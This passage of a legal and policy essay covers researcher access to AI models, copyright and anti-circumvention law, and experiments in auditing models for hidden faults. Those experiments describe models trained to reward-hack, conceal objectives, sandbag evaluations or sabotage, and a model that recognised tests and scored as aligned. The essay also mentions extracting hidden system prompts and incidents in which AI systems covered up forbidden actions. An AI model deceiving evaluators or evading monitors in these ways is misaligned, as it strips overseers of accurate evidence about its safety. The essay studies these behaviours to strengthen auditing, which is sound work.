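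The US Supreme Court went further in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), holding that copying was fair use even though Google had used the copied code in its finished product. Google had taken about 11,500 lines from the Java programming platform so that programmers who knew Java could write apps for Android phones. White reads some of the court's remarks as a challenge to copyright in the structure of programs generally. That reading goes beyond the decision, since the court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the lines. Programmers could already read the lines, so access was not at issue.

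The European Union's Software Directive sets out similar permissions in more detail:

- **Article 5(3)** lets a person with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works while running it in the ways she is entitled to.
- **Article 6** lets such a person decompile a program, meaning turn the machine code back into something readable, if she needs information to make another program work with it. She may not use the information for other purposes.
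- **Article 8** makes contract terms that contradict these permissions void.

The Court of Justice applied Article 5(3) in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012). World Programming had bought copies of a learning edition of SAS's statistical software, run them to see how they behaved, and, without seeing the source code, written a competing program that did the same things. The court held that copyright does not protect what a program does, and that SAS could not use its licence to stop a customer from studying the program while carrying out acts the licence covered.

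The decision comes close to protecting black-box testing, since World Programming learned what it needed from inputs and outputs. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), a Belgian government recruitment office had decompiled part of a program to disable a faulty function. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, even without meeting the conditions of Article 6, although the contract may regulate how. This reasoning is attractive for safety research because some of that work also involves finding and correcting faults.

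All these rules help people who have a copy of a program. Accolade had cartridges, World Programming had licensed software, and the Belgian office had a program it was using. A customer of an AI service never receives the program, so she has no machine code to decompile.

White describes three layers of protection around modern software: unreadable machine code, digital locks, and delivery from remote servers. Reverse-engineering law developed in response to the machine code. Remote delivery makes much of that law irrelevant, even though legislatures wanted people to be able to study the ideas in software.

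A customer can still test the model from outside, and after *SAS* copyright in the program is unlikely to stop her from learning what the program does. The developer's terms of service might stop her, and Article 8 would probably not override them, because it protects people with the right to use a copy and she only has the right to use a service. Researchers get more from these rules when a developer publishes its weights, but then they already have access to the model.

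### Whether copyright covers model weights

Copyright probably does not protect a model's weights. Copyright in Europe and the United States depends on human creative choices. A developer chooses the training data and the design of the network, but software calculates the weights during training. White concludes that the individual numbers are outside copyright because no person chose them.

He also considers whether the weights as a whole could count as a compilation, like an original anthology of poems. US law defines a compilation as a collection of existing material or data, but the weights are created only during training. European law protects a creative selection or arrangement, but the software normally determines how the weights are stored. The EU's separate database right, which protects investment in collecting data, probably does not cover them either.

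White thinks much of the rest of the model is also unprotected by copyright, because developers often use published designs and practical needs dictate many of their choices. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories, for example, will usually have ten outputs. This part of his argument is less convincing for the largest proprietary models, because his examples are mostly small models built with public toolkits, whereas a leading laboratory may write much original code. His conclusion about the weights does not depend on the size of the model.

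If he is right, copyright does not forbid copying the weights, so a research exception would do little for someone who wants them. The developer restricts access by storing the weights on its own machines and through contracts and trade secret law, and a copyright exception would not remove any of these barriers.

Lack of copyright can even make a user's position worse. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a price-comparison website that collected flight data from Ryanair's site against the airline's terms. EU law gives lawful users of protected databases some rights that a contract cannot remove. The court held that those rights do not apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects, so EU database law did not stop Ryanair from restricting the use of such a database by contract. An AI developer could make the same argument about model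 weights if neither right protects them. For this reason, Peter Slowinski, a scholar whom White cites, suggests that copyright in AI software may be desirable mainly because of the exceptions that come with it.

A legislature, on the other hand, gains freedom, because the three-step test would not apply to a law on access to unprotected weights.

A researcher who received a model's weights might need a research exception against novelists or newspapers whose work was in the training data, even if she did not need one against the developer. Models sometimes memorise passages from that data, and the U.S. Copyright Office has said that copying the weights may then amount to copying those passages.

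### A proposed right of access to AI software

White proposes a new statutory right to obtain trained models, including their weights, from companies that dominate a market. A public authority would identify these companies, set fair payment and settle disputes. He suggests that a company that refused could lose the benefit of the data-mining exceptions it used to train its models. Patent law contains a similar bargain, since an inventor must disclose an invention to get a patent.

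Such a penalty would not affect a developer that trained its model on licensed data or in another country. White partly recognises this, and in those situations he proposes court orders or, in extreme cases, a ban on selling the product.

His aim is competition. He accepts that where copyright protects the software, letting rivals use it in the owner's main market would conflict with normal exploitation, which the second part of the three-step test forbids. He therefore favours weighing the three parts together, although the WTO panel treated each as a separate requirement. A safety researcher who may study a model but not offer a competing service has a much better chance of passing the test as it stands.

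Trade agreements are another obstacle. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prohibits each country from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using software from the others. Regulators may still require access for a specific investigation or examination, as long as they protect the material from unauthorised disclosure. The European Union has also accepted source-code clauses in agreements with Japan, New Zealand and Singapore.

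White argues that his proposal would not break such clauses, because a user's right is not a condition of sale. But if the penalty for refusing access is a ban on selling the product, access looks very much like a condition of sale. A law for safety researchers would be less likely to break these clauses if it punished refusal with fines, or if a regulator appointed the researchers for a particular examination. It is also unclear whether "source code" includes weights, since nobody writes them as code.

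### The case for a right to research

Some scholars think the duty to provide access should come from human rights. Christophe Geiger and Bernd Justin Jütte have argued for a "right to research" based on existing rights, including freedom of expression and academic freedom. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be "free of constraint". The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, often called the right to science, and commits governments to respect the freedom that research requires.

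The next step in the argument is that a right is worth little if private owners can prevent people from using it, so the state must sometimes make owners cooperate. White says that Geiger and Jütte (2024) point out in *Copyright as an Access Right* that European copyright law already contains such duties, including the procedures for getting past digital locks. Advocates of access to AI models could similarly argue that if a few companies control systems that affect the public, and outsiders cannot study them properly without the companies' help, freedom of research may require the state to ensure that help.

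Human rights law offers some support for a right of access. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression can entitle a public watchdog to information held by the state, and said that academic researchers also deserve a high level of protection. However, the case did not concern access to a private company's information or models.

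The Charter has the same limitation. It mainly binds EU institutions and member states. The Court of Justice has let workers rely on a few specific Charter rights against private employers, such as paid annual leave, but the guarantee that research be "free of constraint" is much less specific. It most naturally means that the state should not interfere with research. The Charter also protects intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business, so a developer would have its own rights to weigh against the researcher's. It could also argue that compelled access takes its property, as publishers have argued about compulsory deposit of books.

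Under the 2019 copyright decisions, freedom of the press could not justify adding even one exception to the EU's list, so a court is unlikely to create an entire system of access on the basis of freedom of research. The right to science has little legal force in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, because the country signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

These objections are strong against a researcher who asks a court to order access to a model without a statute, but much weaker against a legislature that wants to pass one. European law allows limits on property and business freedom if they serve a legitimate public aim and are proportionate, and freedom of research would help a government defend such a law. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give qualified researchers access to data, through a separate statute on online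 services rather than an exception to copyright.

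## The United States proceeding on AI research, 2023 to 2027

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office to let researchers bypass access controls on AI models to study the models' biases. The Office therefore had to apply copyright's tests to independent AI research. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the request. She thought that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but that the ban on bypassing access controls was not what hindered it.

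### What a petitioner has to prove

The outcome of the AI case depended on how section 1201 defines two terms in its ban. A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password system is the standard example. Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting a work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

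Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, for instance for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, anyone who wants a new temporary exemption from the three-yearly proceeding must show four things:

1. The exemption would cover at least some works that copyright protects.
2. The proposed use probably does not infringe copyright. It is not enough that a court might allow it, and the Office does not use the proceeding to break new ground on fair use.
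3. The ban itself causes the difficulty, and not some other source such as a market trend.
4. The harm is concrete, and more likely than not to occur within the next three years.

The petitioner bears the burden of proof. An exemption, if granted, lifts only the ban on breaking a digital lock. It does not excuse anyone from a contract or another statute, or allow people to distribute tools for breaking locks.

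### From bias to "trustworthiness"

Weiss asked for an exemption "solely for the purpose of researching biases" in generative AI models. He suggested no wording for the rule and did not speak at the hearings, so other supporters made most of the case. They included HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report software flaws; the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research; OpenPolicy, a technology policy firm; and a group of academics, among them Kevin Klyman.

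These supporters thought bias was too narrow a subject and wanted the proposed exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery, impersonations of real people and material that infringes copyright. The Hacking Policy Council first called this "alignment" research. The academics preferred "trustworthiness", which they considered a broader and more common term, and the council adopted it.

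An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but supporters doubted that it would protect all AI safety research. For example, a researcher who manipulated a chatbot into discriminating by race would have found a serious fault, but not obviously a security flaw.

The supporters described three obstacles. AI companies require accounts, which they can revoke. They limit how many requests a user may send in a given time. They also use filters and training to stop their models from producing certain answers. Researchers said they feared losing their accounts and being sued under section 1201.

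Senator Mark Warner and the head of the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section each sent a letter stressing the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. Because the section's lawyers prosecute hacking, researchers had some reason to find its letter reassuring, although it was not a promise not to prosecute.

### Who opposed the exemption

The U.S. Copyright Office listed no AI developers among the opponents. It listed ACT | The App Association, a trade group for software companies; the two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners.

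The opponents first objected that the proposed exemption was too broad. The disc-encryption bodies pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the digital locks that protect films. A lawyer for Joint Creators II said the proposed wording could apply to "any computer under the sun".

They also called the request premature, because legislators and regulators were still working out how to govern AI. This was a weak reason for refusal, since exemptions last only three years and the Office could have reconsidered this one in the next cycle.

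The opponents' best argument was that the companies' terms of use, rather than the ban, restricted the research. They said the researchers had not identified any lock that the ban prevented them from breaking. The Copyright Office has no power to release anyone from a contract.

Because developers did not take part in the proceeding, the Register did not have to consider whether outside research would expose trade secrets or make models easier to steal. The proceeding therefore provides evidence about copyright's own tests but very little about the main objections to compelled access.

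### The class the Register considered

Before applying the tests, the Register narrowed the request to match the evidence. She considered only good-faith trustworthiness research on programs that are part of generative AI systems run by companies as online services.

She accepted "trustworthiness" as a single purpose, although opponents complained that it had no limits. One study in the record tested models on thirteen kinds of forbidden content, from fraud to health advice, using nearly the same methods for each. A legislature could use the same reasoning to define safety research by its methods and good faith, without listing every danger in advance.

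The restriction to online services reflected researchers' complaints, all of which concerned hosted products such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The researchers also cited work on models with downloadable weights, including Meta's Llama 2, but gave no example of anyone obstructing it. According to one of the academics' papers, independent testing concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could run them on their own machines without risking account closure.

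Another problem with the supporters' draft was that it allowed circumvention on a computer system "with the authorization of the owner or operator". That wording suits a researcher who tests her own laptop, but for a hosted service it would protect only people who already had the company's permission and so did not need an exemption. The Register therefore considered research done without permission.

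The Register of Copyrights found that copyright likely protected some of the programs, such as the user interface and the software that filters requests. She left open whether it protects the models themselves. She also doubted that users of a hosted service reach the model in the relevant sense, since other programs may stand between them and the model.

### Fair use applied to AI testing

The researchers did best on fair use. The Register thought it unclear whether their work involved any infringement, but concluded that if it did, all four factors would favour them.

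The supporters said that the purpose of the use was to find and correct flaws in AI systems, and that researchers publish analysis, which is very different from the software they study. They described the work as non-commercial, but Joint Creators II replied that the draft did not exclude commercial users.

On the nature of the work, the Hacking Policy Council argued that the research concerned functional code, which copyright protects less strongly than novels or films. This gave AI researchers an advantage over the scholars of fiction and film who sought the text-mining exemption. Opponents answered that AI might be built into products that play creative works, but this objection was much weaker once the Register limited the class to online AI services.

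The supporters said they would reproduce only small portions of an AI system, even though testing might involve running much of it. The opponents did not address the amount reproduced.

On market harm, the supporters argued that a paper about a chatbot's faults does not replace the chatbot, and that correcting the faults could make the product more valuable. A company might object that bad publicity drives away customers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Register on every proposed exemption, rejected similar reasoning in an objection about the repair of consumer devices. Its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) argued that section 1201 does not exist to protect a manufacturer's reputation, and that people often seek exemptions in order to criticise a work. That argument applies at least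 as well to AI testing.

The fair use conclusion helps advocates of access because an official body found that safety testing satisfies copyright's purpose and market-harm tests. But the finding was conditional, rested on a thin record, and covered only people who send requests to a model and study the answers. Someone who obtained a copy of the weights would take the whole model and could run it as a rival service, so the third and fourth fair use factors, the amount used and market harm, would be much harder to satisfy.

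### Why the measures were not legal locks

The researchers' fair use argument was not enough to win the case, because they also had to show that section 1201 prevented their work. The U.S. Copyright Office found that the section's ban probably did not apply to what researchers were doing with any of the three kinds of measure they had described.

Of the measures considered, account checks came closest to bringing the research under section 1201. A password requirement clearly controls access, and the Register said that hacking past one could violate section 1201 and other laws. But the researchers in the record used valid login details, though sometimes in ways that broke the company's terms. Most federal trial courts to consider the point have held that using valid login details without permission is not circumvention.

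The argument about rate limits failed at an earlier stage, because the Register concluded that they do not control access to a work in the statutory sense. A user can satisfy a rate limit by sending fewer requests, without supplying any information or applying any process. To the Register, some of the conduct that supporters described as evasion looked more like compliance.

The third group consisted of safeguards against harmful answers. Some are separate programs that check requests and responses. Others are hidden instructions that the developer adds to a conversation, or extra training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful text. None of them requires the user to supply anything like a key, and they let through a very wide range of requests. The Register thought they regulate what the model produces, not whether a person can access it. Even if they counted as access controls,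 she doubted that a carefully worded request would circumvent them, because nothing in the record showed that the system processed it differently from any other request.

She added that finding the researchers' conduct outside section 1201 did not mean she approved of their breaking a service's terms. Her reasoning also does not help anyone who wants access to a model's internals, because section 1201 does protect real authentication around a model's weights, provided that copyright covers something behind it.

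### The companies' control of hosted services

The Register's other reason for refusal matters more for compelled access. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from "the third-party control of closed SaaS systems". SaaS, or "software as a service", is software that customers use online while the company runs it on its own machines. A company that dislikes a research project can close the researcher's account whether or not section 1201 exists.

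The researchers themselves had supplied much of the evidence for this. The academics told the Office that the risk of losing an account could by itself discourage people from investigating a model. They and the Hacking Policy Council also cited a paper on legal protection for AI testers that acknowledged it would not prevent account suspensions.

Some of the academics' other complaints had even less to do with locks. Companies changed models without notice while researchers were testing them, withdrew technical outputs that had previously been available, and did not always disclose which model a product was using. Permission to bypass a lock would solve none of these problems. A researcher can repeat her experiment on an unchanged model only if the company keeps that model running, and an unwilling company would have to be legally required to do so.

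The supporters argued that section 1201 still had a "chilling effect", meaning that fear of liability discouraged lawful research. The Register wanted an example of a project that someone had abandoned or avoided because of the section, but found none. One team had limited its tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because of rate limits and the risk of suspension, but did not mention section 1201. Many other teams had tested commercial models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, without reporting any trouble.

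Abandoned research leaves few traces, so requiring examples can be unfair to people who have been deterred. The Register partly allowed for this by saying that petitioners need not always produce a threatening letter or a lawsuit. But the academics were describing their own field, and a single account of a cancelled project would have been stronger evidence than general statements about fear. The Register also saw no objective reason for the fear because she thought a claim under section 1201 would probably fail.

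The Register thought an exemption might even do damage, because if the government exempted some kinds of AI testing from the ban, people might infer that it covered everything else, when it probably did not.

### Where the NTIA disagreed

The NTIA supported an exemption for trustworthiness research, modelled on the one for security research. It agreed with the Register that account requirements and rate limits, as the researchers described them, fell outside section 1201. Developers often give a chatbot a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that users do not see, and train it not to reveal them. Unlike the Register, the NTIA thought that a researcher who got the model to disclose those instructions would be circumventing a technological measure.

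The system prompt example fits the statute better than the others. A system prompt is text that copyright may protect, and the training is meant to keep that text from users. The Register replied only that prompting of the kind described in the record was unlikely to count as circumvention. Her point that countless other requests get through is less convincing here, because those requests do not reveal the hidden text.

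The NTIA also gave more weight to the researchers' fears. It argued that section 1201 still mattered when the terms of service banned the research, because breaking a user agreement may carry a smaller penalty than breaking a federal statute. This is a good answer to the claim that contracts were the only obstacle, since a researcher might be willing to risk losing her account but not to risk a statutory claim. But the argument applies only to conduct that section 1201 covers, and the NTIA had found just one example.

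The NTIA would have dropped the requirement that researchers work on lawfully acquired devices or with the operator's authorisation, so that the exemption would be useful for hosted services. The Register did not need to decide this point, but she called it a "dramatic expansion" and said she would have significant reservations. Earlier exemptions were for people who had lawfully obtained a work or device, while this one would apply mainly to other companies' servers, which the researchers had no legal right to enter. She also mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing researchers would use, which might affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services.

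These reservations show how closely American copyright officials hold to the lawful-access condition, even for research they consider valuable. They also raise the practical question of who would pay for the computing under any law on compelled access. Extra queries to a chatbot may cost a company little, but large automated tests of an expensive model may cost it much more.

### What the denial settled

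The Librarian of Congress followed the Register's advice, and the final rule took effect on 28 October 2024 without an exemption for AI research (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, 2024).

Researchers can still read the outcome as a partial win. The NTIA had argued that uncertainty about section 1201 burdened important research. If the Register decided against an exemption, the NTIA wanted her to state explicitly that the measures in question did not meet the statutory definition, and she largely did. A researcher whose university lawyers worry about section 1201 can now show them an official analysis concluding that ordinary testing of a hosted model probably does not violate it and that the research is probably fair use.

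An exemption would have given firmer protection than the Register's analysis, which does not bind a court and which she repeatedly limited to the record before her. She also declined the NTIA's request to interpret the existing security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it. That exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation, so the NTIA's interpretation would have done little for people who test a hosted service without permission.

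The denial left contracts and computer-crime law unchanged, and it did not decide that AI companies should be free to exclude researchers. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act and that other agencies might already have the power to do so.

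Both sides of the argument about compelled access can cite the denial. Advocates can point to an official finding that the research is valuable, that it is unlikely to harm the market for AI systems, and that the obstacle is the companies' control. Opponents can reply that the Office found no remedy for that control in copyright law and was uneasy about letting researchers use a company's servers without its consent. The two positions are compatible if a separate statute gives researchers lawful access and sets conditions on it.

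### The 2027 cycle

The next proceeding is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On 28 October 2026 the Office published a notice grouping requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must file evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March 2027.

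On its page about the cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office names the subject of only one of the ten classes, Class 8 (software repair), so the page does not show whether any of the other nine covers AI research. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met enough opposition to need a full review. The exemptions for security research and text mining should therefore continue until October 2030.

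Anyone who asks again for an AI research exemption will have to supply three things that were missing in 2024: a measure that controls access, the copyrighted program it protects, and researchers who gave up a particular project because of section 1201. Such researchers may now be harder to find because, according to the 2024 decision, they probably had nothing to fear from the section.

The timetable also suits AI poorly. The NTIA warned that granting exemptions only every three years makes it hard to keep up with new technology, and doubted that the process still properly balanced the interests of owners and users. The 2024 record was largely about GPT-4 and other models of that period, and a new exemption would not take effect until October 2027.

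## Experiments on how much access safety research needs

The researchers in the American proceeding wanted to send prompts to AI models and study the answers. A law on compelled access could give them much more, and whether they need it would matter under copyright's necessity test.

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Several groups have since tested this claim on models with known faults. Prompting often failed when researchers had trained a model to conceal its fault. Retraining or altering a model helped more consistently than reading its activations. Most of these experiments used models that anyone can download, which raises the question of whether safety researchers need proprietary models at all.

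### A game with a hidden objective

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a commercial model cannot tell whether the model is sound or she missed something. Auditing games avoid this problem because one group of researchers trains a fault into a model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

Later work builds on a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or exploiting mistakes in the scoring system that guides a model's training, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) adds that teams with interpretability tools "materially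 outperformed" the team that had no access to the training data.

The game shows that auditors can find a concealed objective if they have enough access. It is much weaker evidence about which kind of access they need, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of interpretability tools from that of training data. A team that can search the data may find text that reveals the objective without examining the model's activations. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to do worst, that team would still have been the restricted one a quarter of the time.

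Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's internals. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to withhold information in its replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

### A game the auditors lost

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test. A developer that trusted the low score might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

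A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability being tested. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

The auditors, a "blue team" of three or four people, had 160 person-hours at first. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

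The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of the sandbagging models, and the team identified the one it had missed. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The team's final score was two out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Prompting failed largely because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. Probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them. Taylor and colleagues considered training the most effective detection method the blue team tried. They give no detection rates because they had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game.

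The setup was deliberately difficult. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might, and a model that learned to underperform by accident could be easier to catch. In the practice game, where the red team made little effort, reading transcripts and prompting mostly worked, although one sandbagging model still went undetected. However, it may be easier to elicit the full abilities of a model that underperforms because of a password than those of a model that underperforms to serve goals of its own.

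The auditors' poor score matters less to a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the regulator needs the restored test score and does not have to prove that the model was sandbagging. For that purpose, the experiment supports a right to fine-tune the model, which the developer can allow on its own machines.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat each investigation many times with different tools.

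They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained each copy to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to admit to the behaviour, one of which worked better than the other. Using every combination of behaviour and methods produced 56 models.

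The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus special ways of prompting, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
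| Chat, plus a second AI model that sets up many chances for the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes many pieces of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three methods that worked best were all black-box tools, which seems to weaken the case for access to a model's internals. But these methods require more than a chat window. The researcher has to be able to write the beginning of the model's answer, or send text without the usual markers that separate the user from the assistant. Researchers might be unable to use these methods if a law required only "black-box access" and developers could comply by providing an ordinary customer account.

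The special prompting methods also achieved nothing until a second model generated prompts in bulk. The agent often failed to use them, or used them badly. An auditor therefore needs enough queries and computing power to run such a system. A developer that sets a low limit on requests could make otherwise good access almost useless.

The results for tools that read or alter activations depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. In one set of runs, chat alone exposed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, raised that to eight, but two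 of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

A tool could also find the right evidence without the agent understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder picked up concepts related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

None of the tools helped much with the hardest targets, which were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training in concealment. The best one improved on plain chat by 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against relying on a tool that has worked on only one type of model, since nobody knows which type a future commercial model will resemble.

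These figures also depend on the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by current standards. A more capable agent or a human specialist might make better use of the internals. The faults were narrow and deliberately added, which probably makes them easier to find than faults that emerge gradually over a full training run.

### Where prompting is enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access. The experiments suggest that this depends on how well the model conceals the fault.

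Prompting works well for finding faults that a model shows openly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that an Anthropic agent that simply held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten implanted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. A human working with an auditing agent caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. By contrast, Taylor's auditors, who were looking for models that concealed their behaviour, flagged every harmless model in the first round.

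Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, make a similar distinction. They think behavioural tests are enough to measure bias or show that a model has a certain ability, but cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as one that never had it.

This argument is sound, but it gives limited support to the case for access. Inspecting a model's internals would settle the matter only if interpretability tools could reliably identify an objective, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that these tools are not yet mature enough. They also propose adding internal evidence to the existing voluntary arrangements between developers and evaluators, but do not call for a legal duty in the near term.

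### Testing a model by changing it

Prompting a model cannot rule out that it will give a dangerous answer, so Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, modified the model itself to get a more cautious estimate of its capabilities. They compare this to testing a building under much heavier loads than it will normally carry.

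In one experiment, researchers took 65 versions of a small open model that had been trained to suppress hazardous biological knowledge and measured how much of it different kinds of test could recover. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based methods. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied private prompt-based tests that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as those tests on 60 of the 65.

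If a researcher presents the result of such a test as a forecast of ordinary use, a developer could fairly object that its customers cannot modify the model, so the test overstates what they could get out of it. The result is still useful as a safety margin, and it realistically measures the danger if a thief obtains the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The main weakness is that all 65 versions came from one eight-billion-parameter model, and larger models may respond differently.

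When Anthropic tested its proprietary model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and at choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted from the model's activations a pattern associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) notes that the subtraction only partly solved the problem.

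An outside tester limited to prompts could have reported the 0% in good faith. This is the most direct evidence that access to internals can change the conclusion of a safety test on a commercial model. It is only one case, and it required altering activations, which a researcher can do remotely if the developer's interface allows it. None of the experiments on fine-tuning or altering activations required researchers to have their own copy of the weights, although those who used open models did have one.

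### What interpretability delivers at present

Opponents of compelled access could argue that developers' own staff, who can examine everything, still cannot explain how their models work. This is largely true. For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described a similar shift a year earlier.

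Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic has used this approach to build monitors for its production systems, but does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not directly require the description to be true or readable, and the team checked its findings with other methods.

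During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its answer. AI agents that used the tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. That result matters for the hidden-objective game, where nobody could separate the value of the training data from the value of access to the model's internals.

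Three months later, a team that included several of the same researchers released *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The team collected unexpected behaviour from language models and tested explanations for it by changing details of the prompt. They then asked AI agents to predict how each change would affect the model's answer. Disappointingly, agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

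The two results are compatible because finding a planted objective and predicting the effect of an edited prompt are different tasks. They suggest that reading activations helps with some questions and adds nothing for others. The same is true of probes. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In the sandbagging game, however, the probes reacted to double negatives.

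These limits are a strong argument against a law that would treat an internal inspection as proof of safety, but a weaker one against research access, because researchers need to improve these unreliable tools.

Testing from outside may also be getting less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers rely on reading it. Lindsey worries that more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

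Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents in which AI systems have attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what was going on inside the model when it acted. Why a model acted as it did in a particular incident is a much narrower question than whether the model is safe, and current tools are better suited to narrow questions.

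### Whether open models are good enough

The experiments by Taylor, Sheshadri and Che all used versions of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models. Much research on auditing methods can evidently proceed without a developer's permission.

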